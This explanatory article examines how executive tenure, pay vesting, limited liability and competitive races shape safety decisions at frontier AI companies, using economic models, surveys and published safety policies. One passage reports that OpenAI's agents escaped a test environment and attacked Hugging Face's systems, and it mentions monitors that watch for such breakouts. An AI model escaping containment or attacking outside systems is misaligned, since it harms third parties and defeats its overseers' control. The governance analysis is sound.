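# Leadership tenure and time horizons in frontier AI companies

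## Who decides at a frontier AI company, and what a time horizon is

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, which write, program, run experiments and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a published policy on severe risks, including Meta, Cohere and Naver. Laws in California and the European Union are also starting to define the term, partly by how much computation is used to train a model. The severe risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both sets of rules, include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

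The people who run frontier AI companies hold their posts, shares and board seats for limited periods. Harm from their decisions may come after they have left, or affect people with no connection to the company. Sociologists who study accidents have long asked whether leaders in this position look far enough ahead, mostly in relation to oil companies and nuclear weapons. Asking the same question about AI requires knowing who makes the decisions.

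### Training, testing and release

A frontier AI company decides whether to train a more capable model, what tests the model must pass, and whether to release it to the public or only to its own staff. Governments mostly leave these decisions to the company. The Next Web (2026) reported that no American or European authority had to approve OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release around the start of September 2026. Under a US executive order, developers can voluntarily give government agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before its general release. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, but has no power to approve it before release.

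Within the company, the chief executive usually makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, safety advisers review the test results and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person they name, then decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the advisers to renewable one-year terms and may decide without them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a similar process. Staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and make the development and release decisions that depend on it.

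The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and can overrule some of these decisions. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and the framework lets the board reverse a decision. California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter said the agreements confirm the committee's authority to delay or block a release, but would not say whether it had ever done so, the news agency UNB reported. Because this power may never have been used, it is hard to know how much weight to give it. At Anthropic, executives normally approve the risk report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect most of the directors. The board and the Trust must both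 approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

Shareholders elect directors but rarely vote on a particular model. A controlling shareholder, one with enough votes to choose the board, therefore picks the people who oversee those decisions. The founders of Meta and of Google's parent company Alphabet hold shares with extra votes for this purpose. Outside investors have looser influence, through money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion that Anthropic has raised and roughly $800 billion that it has committed to spend on computing power. An investor has no say over next month's release, but a company with bills that large has to keep investors or customers willing to pay them.

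Staff run training and tests, and can sometimes stop them. At OpenAI, automated monitors watch for models that try to break out of their test environments or steal data. The company expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the complete risk report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy.

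In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI's agents had by then escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Separately, early evidence suggested that the unreleased Astra might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Fortune (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. The announcement does not name any individual who made the decision.

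### One executive, from hiring to the last share

Pay and shares have their own schedules. Ana Ruiz, an imaginary executive, becomes head of research at an AI company on 1 January 2027. Her employer is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic describes itself as one. This legal form affects what directors must consider, but not the length of Ana's contract.

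Most of her pay comes as restricted stock units, or RSUs. Each is a promise of one share, which the company delivers once she has met certain conditions. Ana gets 40,000. They vest, meaning that they become hers, over four years of service: 10,000 on her first anniversary and 2,500 every three months after that. The numbers are invented, though the pattern is a familiar one at American technology companies. If she resigns after eleven months she gets nothing. (Many private companies also withhold the shares until the company lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer, since until then there is no ready market for them. Ana's does.)

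Ana's company lists on 1 July 2029. Anthropic began the listing process in earnest on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company offers shares to the public. A listing normally brings a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell. Ana's lasts 180 days, until late December. She can then sell all 27,500 of her vested shares, just under three years after she started. The remaining 12,500 vest by 1 January 2031.

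She also earns a cash bonus for 2029. The company pays half of it early in 2030 and holds the other half until early 2033. Paying part of an award years after the employee earned it is called deferral. Suppose an investigation in 2032 finds that Ana approved a model whose safety tests were incomplete. The company can cancel the half it still holds, which is called malus. To recover the half it has already paid, it needs a clawback, a right to take back pay after the employee has received it. Malus is easier because the company doesn't have to recover money that Ana may already have spent.

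By then Ana has left. She resigned on 30 June 2031, after a tenure (time in the post) of four and a half years, and sold her last share in the spring of 2032. If the model does its worst damage in 2036, the company has no unpaid bonus to cancel, and she loses nothing if the share price falls. The company can claw back pay she has already received only if her contract allows it that late.

### Four clocks

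A decision-maker's time horizon is how far into the future they consider, or are paid for, the consequences of their decisions. People use the phrase for several different lengths of time, and Ana's case shows how they differ.

She held the post for four and a half years. She could sell most of her shares after a shorter wait, but the wait could have been much longer. A company could let her leave in 2031 and forbid her to sell before 2040. Her tenure limits how long she has power over decisions, while the date she can sell determines how long she can still lose money from the results, so researchers who measure one learn little about the other.

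Ana's investors have their own time horizons. A venture capital fund typically invests money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families for about ten years, by the end of which it must sell its holdings and return the proceeds. The managers of a fund that started in 2022 will therefore want the company to be listed or sold by about 2032, whether or not Ana agrees with the timing. A technology company that invests its own profits in an AI developer has no such deadline, so investors' time horizons differ.

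A time horizon can also mean how far into the future Ana cares about. She may think about the world her children will live in, or about what historians will write. No contract records this, so outsiders have to infer it from what she says and does, which is weak evidence when she has reasons to sound far-sighted. It also need not match how long a person holds power, since a founder can keep every share for twenty years and think only about the next model, while a director with six months left to serve may worry about the next century.

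A short horizon does not always lead to bad decisions. Short-termism means giving up larger long-run value for a smaller gain that shows sooner, and an executive about to retire may not make that trade. Economists have built formal models of when a short horizon leads to short-termism.

### Too short a view, or the wrong incentives

The worry about short tenure predates the current AI industry. In *Rational Accidents*, a book on how experts judge the reliability of dangerous technologies, Downer (2024) observed that managers hold their posts for a few years at a time and that companies need strategies that satisfy investors and produce good quarterly earnings reports. He argued that this makes it hard to create "accountability structures that prioritize the prevention of very rare accidents", however much damage those accidents might do.

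Suppose that skipping a precaution creates a 1% chance of disaster each year. The chance of a disaster is about 4% during a manager's four-year tenure, but close to 40% over fifty years. The savings from skipping the precaution improve the manager's results every year, so it can be dropped even if everyone involved is competent and well-intentioned.

Two things could weaken the argument when it comes to AI. Founders may stay far longer than hired managers do, and if the more alarming forecasts are right, serious harm could arrive while today's leaders are still in their posts. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, quotes Downer's observation in a general catalogue of reasons why companies take too little care. When he turns to frontier AI, though, he gives more room to other causes, such as the race for market share, the cost of safety research that rivals can copy,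 and overconfident founders. His proposed remedy is insurance, which would turn a distant accident into a higher premium now. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer, but he does concede that insurers feel short-term pressure as well.)

A rival diagnosis is that AI leaders may see far ahead and still hurry, with competition as one possible reason. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki expects the risks of AI to grow. He thinks no company has solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Yet the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive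 systems" against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this argument circular, and it appears to be. Pachocki also warned, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Whether or not he is right, Pachocki is thinking further ahead than the next quarterly report.

Anthropic has written the competitive argument into its scaling policy. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says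 it remains free to pause in other circumstances (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the change adds little to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

The argument that competitors leave a company no choice is convenient for any company that would rather not stop, which is a reason for some doubt. OpenAI's pause in August suggests there is some choice, since the company slowed down without waiting for anyone else and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. But the pause in training lasted two weeks, and Astra was released within about three weeks of the announcement.

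The other reason to hurry is that people outside the company bear costs it doesn't have to cover, which economists call externalities. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the early release is bad for the world overall. But if the company is worth $500 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It therefore expects to gain from releasing early, even if its chief executive plans to stay for forty years and never sells a share.

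Real companies may bear more of the harm they cause than that. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers would be "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages a court might order. This is somewhat reassuring for harms a company could pay for, but less so for harms in the trillions. He also doubts that developers would be liable for some of the harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because proving who caused what would be so difficult.

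The right remedy depends on the diagnosis. If Ana could not sell until 2040, she would have good reason to care about the share price in 2040, but no new reason to care about damage that never affects the share price. With her fortune tied up in one company, she might also become keener to win the race. Even an executive who means to leave in December would care about an insurance premium due this year. The two problems can also make each other worse. Trout describes a fight for market dominance in which immediate competitive pressure crowds out long-term safety, and a leader who expects to lose the company next year if a rival gets ahead has, in practice, a horizon of one year.

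## Economic theory of short-sighted decisions

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes conditions in which caring about the share price leads managers to harm their companies. They sacrifice future profits to improve current ones, even though this never fools investors. Economists had long doubted that managers who wanted a high share price would do this, because investors who understand the business should notice the sacrifice and pay less for the shares. The finance scholar Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers are short-sighted when they own too little stock or misunderstand what determines its price, which implies that caring more about the share price should make them behave better.

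### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

In Stein's model, a company's earnings each year have a lasting part, which drifts up and down over time, and a part due to luck, which vanishes the next year. Nobody, including the manager, can see the two parts separately. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast later years. If earnings are a dollar higher than expected, investors raise their forecast for every future year by a fraction of a dollar.

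The manager can also raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for example by selling an asset too early or turning down a good investment. Investors can't see how much she borrows. If shareholders require a 10% return, the first dollar she borrows reduces next year's earnings by $1.10, and each further dollar reduces them by more because she has to give up better and better projects. The company is therefore worth most in the long run if she borrows nothing.

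Suppose a manager sells a tenth of her shares each year, and investors raise their earnings forecast for every future year by 20 cents for each extra dollar the company earns now. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat her as if she owned the whole company. She receives the extra dollar as a dividend. At a 10% return, the higher forecast adds $2 to the company's value, and she collects a tenth of that when she sells, so she gains $1.20 in total. The cost of borrowing that dollar from next year's earnings falls only on the nine-tenths she has kept. She therefore keeps borrowing until the last dollar costs about $1.47, and turns down hidden investments that would return up to 47%, though her shareholders would want any that returned more than 10%.

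The general condition is

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

where b is the amount she borrows, c′(b) is next year's cost of the last dollar, r is the return shareholders require, π is the fraction of her shares that she sells, and α is the weight investors put on current earnings. If π is zero, the cost of the last dollar is 1 + r and she borrows nothing. The more she sells, the more she borrows.

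Investors can work out how much a manager in her position will borrow from future earnings, and they subtract it from the earnings she reports, so the share price is right on average. But she still has a reason to keep borrowing. If she reported honestly for a year, investors would subtract the usual amount anyway and conclude that the business was getting worse. If they trusted her and subtracted nothing, she could fool them by borrowing again. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

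The fraction sold can represent several kinds of pressure, such as the chance that a takeover forces the manager to sell or the company's need to raise money by issuing new shares. An AI company that needs investors to keep paying for its computing power is therefore under this pressure even if none of its executives plans to sell shares.

Start-ups, though, should feel less pressure to inflate their earnings than mature companies. As Stein pointed out, current earnings reveal little about a company whose main product doesn't exist yet, so investors give them little weight and managers gain little by inflating them. But investors in a young company may watch a different number. In Aghion and Stein (2008), *Growth versus Margins*, a manager can work on increasing sales or on raising the profit on each sale. If she cares about the current share price, she favours growth when investors watch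 growth, and investors have good reason to watch it once they know she is pursuing it. At an AI company, revenue growth, or perhaps a new AI model's test scores, could have the same effect as earnings in Stein's 1989 model.

The model applies only when investors can't see the borrowing. Investors can see a new factory, so a manager gains less by cancelling one than by cutting spending they can't distinguish from ordinary running costs. By the same reasoning, an AI company would cut safety testing before data centres. Publishing test results would reduce the temptation, provided outsiders could tell a thorough test from a quick one.

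This also makes the theory hard to check, because the most important cuts don't appear in company accounts. Jensen noted that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which suggests that investors aren't short-sighted. Stein replied that this is weak evidence about managers, since a manager who accepts only projects with very high returns will announce only very good projects, which investors will welcome. His own evidence is a single case. The chip maker Analog Devices had a subsidiary that invested in young technology firms, whose losses did not appear in the parent company's accounts until the accounting rules changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while the company's in-house research budget kept growing. This pattern is consistent with the theory, but also with many other explanations.

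Two other assumptions matter for AI. The model assumes that managers care about the current share price, without explaining why companies would pay them in a way that encourages this. It also assumes that the cost of every shortcut comes the following year, whereas skipping a safety precaution may do a company no harm for ten years and then destroy it.

### Pay that continues after retirement

An obvious remedy is to make the executive wait before she can sell her shares, but how long she should wait is less clear. In *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues (2012) worked out the best contract for a company that can't observe whether its chief executive is putting in less effort, saving money privately, or raising this year's return at the expense of a later one. Their examples of the last include cutting investment in factory safety, because that investment pays off only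 if there is a disaster.

If executives could not shift returns between years, the company would have no reason to link a retired executive's income to its later performance. She can no longer affect that performance, so the link would only expose her to risk. But if she can take a shortcut whose damage stays hidden for several years, the contract has to keep her income linked to the company's performance for that long after she leaves. Otherwise she could take the shortcut in her last year and collect the benefit before anyone noticed.

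In one of their examples, an executive works for three years and is paid for five, and the damage from a shortcut comes to light after one year. Suppose that a shortcut adds 0.8 percentage points to this year's return for each point it takes from next year's. Under the contract, an extra 1% return in year three raises her pay by a third of 1% in each of years three, four and five, or 1% of a year's pay in total. An extra 1% in year four, after she has retired, raises her pay by 0.4% in each of years four and five, or 0.8% in total. If she takes a shortcut in year three that lowers the year-four return by one point, she gains and loses the same 0.8% of a year's pay, so she has no reason to take it. Returns in year five don't affect her pay, because any damage she did has come to light by year four.

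The example assumes that she values later pay as much as earlier pay. If she is impatient, the contract has to link her pay more strongly to later returns. That exposes her to more risk, and the company has to pay her more in total to make up for it.

A company could put a chief executive's pay into an account that holds both cash and shares and let her withdraw a little each year, including after she leaves. Delaying her pay isn't enough on its own, because shares that have fallen in value no longer give her much reason to work. Suppose she has $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, and is deciding whether to give up a holiday for a project that would raise the company's value by 10%. If the holiday is worth 6% of her total pay, it and the project are each worth $600,000 to her. If the share price then halves, the project is worth $300,000 to her and the holiday $420,000. The company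 can make the two equal again by moving $1.2 million of her cash into shares, without giving her any new money.

Edmans and colleagues prefer gradual vesting to clawbacks because vesting works automatically, while a clawback requires a board to decide to take money back. Ana Ruiz, the imaginary head of research, left in June 2031 and sold her last share the following spring. If a shortcut at her company could stay hidden for five years, gradual vesting would have tied some of her pay to the company's returns until 2036, the year of the worst damage.

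Making executives hold shares for longer isn't always better, even in theory. Other economists have modelled executives who can reduce their risk only by selling shares, and found that companies do best when they let them sell fairly early and accept some short-termism. The account avoids this trade-off by letting the executive convert shares into cash that stays in the account.

The contract also relies on the company knowing the longest that damage can stay hidden. This may be reasonable for accounting tricks, but nobody knows how long a dangerous flaw in an AI model could go unnoticed. The contract also assumes that the damage eventually reduces the company's returns, and that the executive serves a fixed term without resigning early or losing her job. Finally, it rules out short-termism entirely, which makes sense only if preventing it is worth the extra pay. In *CEO Horizon, Optimal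 Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, Marinovic and Varas note that such a contract is most helpful where manipulation is very costly to the company or easy to rule out. A failure that destroys the company is very costly, but it may not be easy to rule out.

### How long is long enough?

A holding period works only if it is long enough relative to the time the damage takes to appear. Suppose an executive holds $100 million of shares in her company. Skipping a safety test would immediately raise their value by 5%, because the company would save money and release its model sooner. It would also add 10 percentage points to the chance of a failure that destroys the company. The wait for that failure is random and follows an exponential distribution with an average of five years, so a failure still to come is equally likely to happen in the next month however long the wait has already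 been.

If she runs the test, her shares stay worth $100 million. If she skips it and can sell after H years, she can expect, in millions of dollars,

105 × [1 − 0.10 × (1 − e^(−H/5))]

The term in parentheses is the proportion of these extra failures that have happened by year H. It is 18% after one year and 63% after five. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what she can expect if she skips the test.

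| She sells after | 10 points of added risk, average wait 5 years | 10 points of added risk, average wait 2 years | 1 point of added risk, average wait 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 103.1 | 100.9 | 104.8 |
| 3 years | 100.3 | 96.8 | 104.5 |
| 5 years | 98.4 | 95.4 | 104.3 |
| 10 years | 95.9 | 94.6 | 104.1 |
| Never | 94.5 | 94.5 | 103.95 |

With an average wait of five years, running the test is worth it to her only if she can't sell for at least about 3.2 years. With an average wait of two years, the threshold is 1.3 years. The threshold is always about 65% of the average wait, so it would be 13 years for a danger that takes 20 years to appear on average. A five-year holding period could therefore be more than enough for a failure that tends to appear within a few years, but much too short for one that takes decades.

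These figures assume that she cares only about the expected value of her shares, and not about her job, reputation or conscience. If she dislikes risk, a somewhat shorter wait before selling would be enough to make her want the test. The figures also assume that buyers don't know she skipped it. Buyers who knew would pay less because of the remaining danger, so she could expect only $94.5 million whenever she sold, and she would run the test even if she planned to sell the next morning. Letting investors see what the company has tested can therefore give her the same incentive as a long holding period, at least for risks that threaten the company itself.

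If skipping the test instead adds only one percentage point to the chance of failure, she gains by skipping it however long she has to wait, as the last column shows. Even if she never sells, she can expect $103.95 million. A 5% gain outweighs an added risk of losing everything as long as that risk is below about 4.8 percentage points.

No holding period makes her count the externality, which is the harm the failure would do to people outside the company. If the company is worth $100 billion, skipping the test adds $5 billion to its value. If the failure would also do $10 trillion of harm to outsiders, one extra percentage point of risk costs them $100 billion on average.

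### Nobody can lose more than they own

Making the company pay for the harm in court would solve this only in principle, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay $10 trillion, and in this example the failure has already destroyed it. One extra percentage point of risk would be a bad bet for the owners only if they had about $500 billion to lose, which is five times what the company is worth.

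*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how being unable to pay for all the harm they might cause affects the care people take. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000, since either would cost them everything. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

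In Shavell's model, precautions that cost x reduce the probability of an accident to p(x). The best level of precaution for society minimises x + p(x) × harm. If a risk-neutral company has to pay for any accident it causes, but its assets are smaller than the harm, it minimises x + p(x) × assets instead and so takes too few precautions. It may also enter a business that does more harm than good, because it counts all of the profit but only part of the damage.

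Limited liability further reduces what the shareholders can lose. If the company owes more than it owns, they generally lose their shares but keep their other assets. But *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of limited-liability company for AI agents, points to existing legal doctrines that can make owners responsible for harm their companies cause. The usual defence of limited liability is that it encourages people to start businesses, but it encourages risky businesses too.

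The liability rule also affects whether a company takes precautions. Suppose a $5 billion precaution would reduce the chance of a huge accident from 6% to 5%, and the company has $100 billion to lose. Under strict liability, the company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. The precaution then saves it only 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the courts regard this precaution as proper care, taking it removes the whole 6% chance of losing $100 billion, which is worth $6 billion, so the company takes it. Shavell found that negligence rules can have this effect even when a company couldn't pay for all the harm. But they require courts to know what proper care is, which is difficult when the technology is new.

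Companies in this position have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for damage that they would never have had to pay for. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and the premium then reflects the expected harm to everyone. But if insurers can't see how careful a company is, insurance may make it less careful, because it no longer risks its own money. Governments can also require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that this may keep out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage in a rare accident, but its expected damage may be only $100,000, which a small company may be able to pay.

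Trout objects that the judgment-proof model is too simple, because it ignores a company's future profits and anything its leaders value other than money. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Counting the company's whole market value as the amount at stake, as the worked example does, removes part of his objection, because the share price includes the profits that investors expect. He is probably right that cash reserves wouldn't change much. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a company that could survive a $20 billion bill would still be judgment-proof against a $10 trillion one.

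The model assumes that courts can establish who caused the harm and how much it cost. If they can't, companies have even less reason to be careful than their assets suggest.

### A patient company in a race

The executive in the worked example had no rivals. If another company is about to release a similar model, she can lose the market by waiting, and the delay may not make anyone much safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). One company spends less on safety to develop faster, others do the same, and this can continue until even the winner gains almost nothing.

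*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early mathematical model from Armstrong and colleagues in 2016. In the model, each company decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. A disaster at any one company leaves all of them with nothing, so a company can't protect itself just by being careful.

Companies can end up in a race that they would prefer did not exist. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, dividing the same resources among more companies makes the race faster and more dangerous. If the market is large enough, companies keep racing even though they expect success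 to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If one company could convincingly commit to going slower, the others would slow down too, and all of them could be better off.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two companies to test whether companies that care enough about the distant future would find a way to stop AI development. Each company can develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge also improves, but more slowly than the AI of a company at full speed. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profits rise with its own progress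 and fall with its rival's.

Suppose each unit of a company's own progress increases its profits at a rate of 2, each unit of its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains half a unit of speed, which adds 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5, to its profit growth. If the risk of disaster from racing is below 0.5 on the same scale, they can't sustain a safe pace, because either would do better by racing alone.

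The calculation is different for a company whose rival will race whatever it does. Its rival's progress hurts it in any case, so it loses 0.5 × 2, or 1.0, by slowing down. If the risk is between 0.5 and 1.0, both companies would prefer a safe pace, but neither will slow down against a rival that always races. In one of the paper's examples, where the risk is 0.9, a company with a small lead would end up about 1.5% worse off if it slowed down until its rival caught up than if it kept racing. The expectation that both will always race fails only when the risk is above 1.0, because a leader would then gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

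In this model, patient companies can sustain a safe pace in more situations because the danger grows as a race goes on, and they give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. If the danger stays the same however far AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, patience does not affect when they can do this. In intermediate cases, even a patient company keeps racing if it expects its rival to do the same.

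Cooperation also depends on what the companies can see of each other's work. If they can hide new models for long enough before releasing them, a company that cheats can build a large lead before its rival reacts, and at intermediate levels of risk this makes cooperation impossible. In a related model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from building more powerful AI, not from owning it. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens. They are certain to do so if each has too little trust that the other is rational. Finding out faster doesn't always help, however, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

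People in a simplified version of the race behave somewhat as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players took their opponent's previous choices into account and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Players in a game have far less to lose than an AI company, so this is modest evidence about how real leaders would act.

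Competition discourages only some kinds of safety work. Trout expects AI companies to work hard on frequent failures that annoy customers, such as models that make up facts, because fixing them helps win business. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward.

All the race models simplify heavily. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two companies, assume both judge the danger accurately, and let a company pause and restart at no cost beyond the profits it misses. A third competitor, or a chief executive who greatly underestimates the risk, could make a safe pace harder to sustain. The companies in their model also consider only their own lost profits from a disaster. If they counted some of the harm to everyone else, they would slow down together in more situations.

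## Surveys of executives and natural experiments on pay

In late 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, business school professors Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked finance chiefs what they would do to avoid disappointing investors. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005) draws on survey answers from 401 companies and long interviews with 20 executives. About 78% of those surveyed said they would give up some of the company's value to keep its earnings smooth.

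One survey question asked executives what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Among those at listed companies, 80% agreed that it might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% agreed that it might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% said it might change an accounting assumption.

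The answer about delaying projects is more informative than the one about spending, because executives were told that the delay would cost the company something. Some research and advertising is wasteful, and cutting it may do no harm.

| What the company might do | All listed companies | Listed technology companies | Listed companies without profits | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% | 90.0% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
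| Delay a project at a small loss of value | 55.3% | 71.8% | 70.7% | 59.1% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy this quarter | 39.1% | 62.5% | 56.6% | 43.2% |
| Change an accounting assumption | 7.9% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.6% |

The figures for listed companies are based on about 300 responses, and those for private companies on fewer than 50. The sample included only about 40 technology companies, which made software or biotech products. They were still more willing than other companies to delay a project, and the difference was statistically significant. Frontier AI companies are technology companies and often unprofitable, so they are closest to the columns with high figures, although they are only loosely comparable to software companies in 2003.

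The professors also described an imaginary company that can raise money at 12% and finds a project that will return 16% and is no riskier than the rest of its business. The project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. If earnings would still match analysts' forecasts exactly, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If the same project meant missing the forecast by 10 cents, the average fell to 59%, and to 51% at technology companies.

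Some 86% of executives agreed that hitting targets builds credibility with investors, and 82% that it supports the share price. Managers' reputation outside the company was also a reason for 77%, while only 40% mentioned bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one interviewee said. Longer vesting would not remove this motive, because an executive who fears for her job has a reason to hit the target even if she can't sell any shares for ten years. At private companies, only 39% mentioned the share price, but 70% said that hitting targets helps them keep to the terms of their loans. An AI company that borrows to build data centres may face the same pressure from its lenders, whether or not it is publicly listed.

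Only about one in ten of the executives the professors approached replied. The professors acknowledged that people don't always do what they say and that some may have repeated what they learned in business school. They suggested that the true figures could be higher, since managers dislike admitting that they destroy value. Such reluctance seems a weak reason to expect higher figures, though, because 15 of the 20 interviewees thought every company would or should take such steps, as long as the sacrifice was not too large.

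Many of the executives saw the sacrifice as the lesser evil because they believed investors punish even a narrow miss severely. If they were right, a small sacrifice might leave shareholders better off and would not count as short-termism.

*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, a follow-up article by Graham and colleagues, concluded that companies destroy more value by trying to hit earnings targets than the high-profile frauds of the time did. This conclusion is hard to check because a spending cut made to hit a target looks the same in the accounts as one made for a good reason.

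### How long pay lasts

The surveys don't show whether finance chiefs would have answered differently under a different pay package. To study that, researchers first needed to measure how long executives' pay takes to vest. In *Duration of Executive Compensation*, Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014) built a measure that is essentially the average vesting period of the different parts of an executive's pay, with larger sums counting for more.

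Suppose that Ana Ruiz, the imaginary head of research, receives $1 million in cash in her first year, and that her 40,000 restricted stock units are worth $100 each. She doesn't have to wait for the cash, and the units vest an average of 2.2 years after the grant. The average wait for her pay, weighted by value, is therefore about 1.8 years, less than half of the four years over which her units vest.

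That would make her fairly typical. FCLTGlobal's *The Risk of Rewards* gives an average of 1.7 years for chief executives in the MSCI All Country World Index, which covers large companies in rich and emerging economies. In the earlier worked example, where a hidden failure took an average of five years to appear, the executive had to wait about 3.2 years before running the safety test was worth it to her.

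An earlier version of the study, *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (2012), found that companies whose executive pay vested sooner had higher abnormal accruals. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that cash receipts and the normal pattern of the business don't explain, and they can be a sign that managers have inflated earnings. But boards choose the vesting periods, and Gopalan and colleagues found that these are longer at companies with more growth opportunities and more long-term assets. A company may therefore have both short vesting periods and little research because it has few worthwhile long-term projects.

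*Analyzing Time-Based Vesting Periods* (Yu, 2025) reports that performance-based awards have become more common over the past 14 years, partly because shareholders wanted to hold executives to account. But executives can sometimes reach an accounting target by cutting investment. ISS-Corporate's *Performance-Based Compensation vs. Extended Vesting* reports that some investors have begun to favour simpler awards that vest over a longer period.

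### Vesting dates fixed years earlier

To separate the effect of pay from the effect of a company's prospects, researchers look for natural experiments, in which an outside event or an old decision changes an executive's incentives for reasons unrelated to current business. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) used vesting dates. A board that grants shares in 2006 to vest in the third quarter of 2009 can hardly know how good the company's investment opportunities will be in that quarter. But the chief executive knows well in advance that the shares will vest then, and executives tend to sell some of their shares at vesting to spread their risk or pay the tax.

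The study covers 26,724 company-quarters, with pay data from 2006 to 2010. It compares each company with itself in quarters when more or less of the chief executive's equity vested. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more equity than usual. Growth in spending on research and equipment fell by the equivalent of 0.2% of the company's assets a year. At the median company, with assets of $856 million, that is about $1.8 million a year, or 11% of the average rate of investment.

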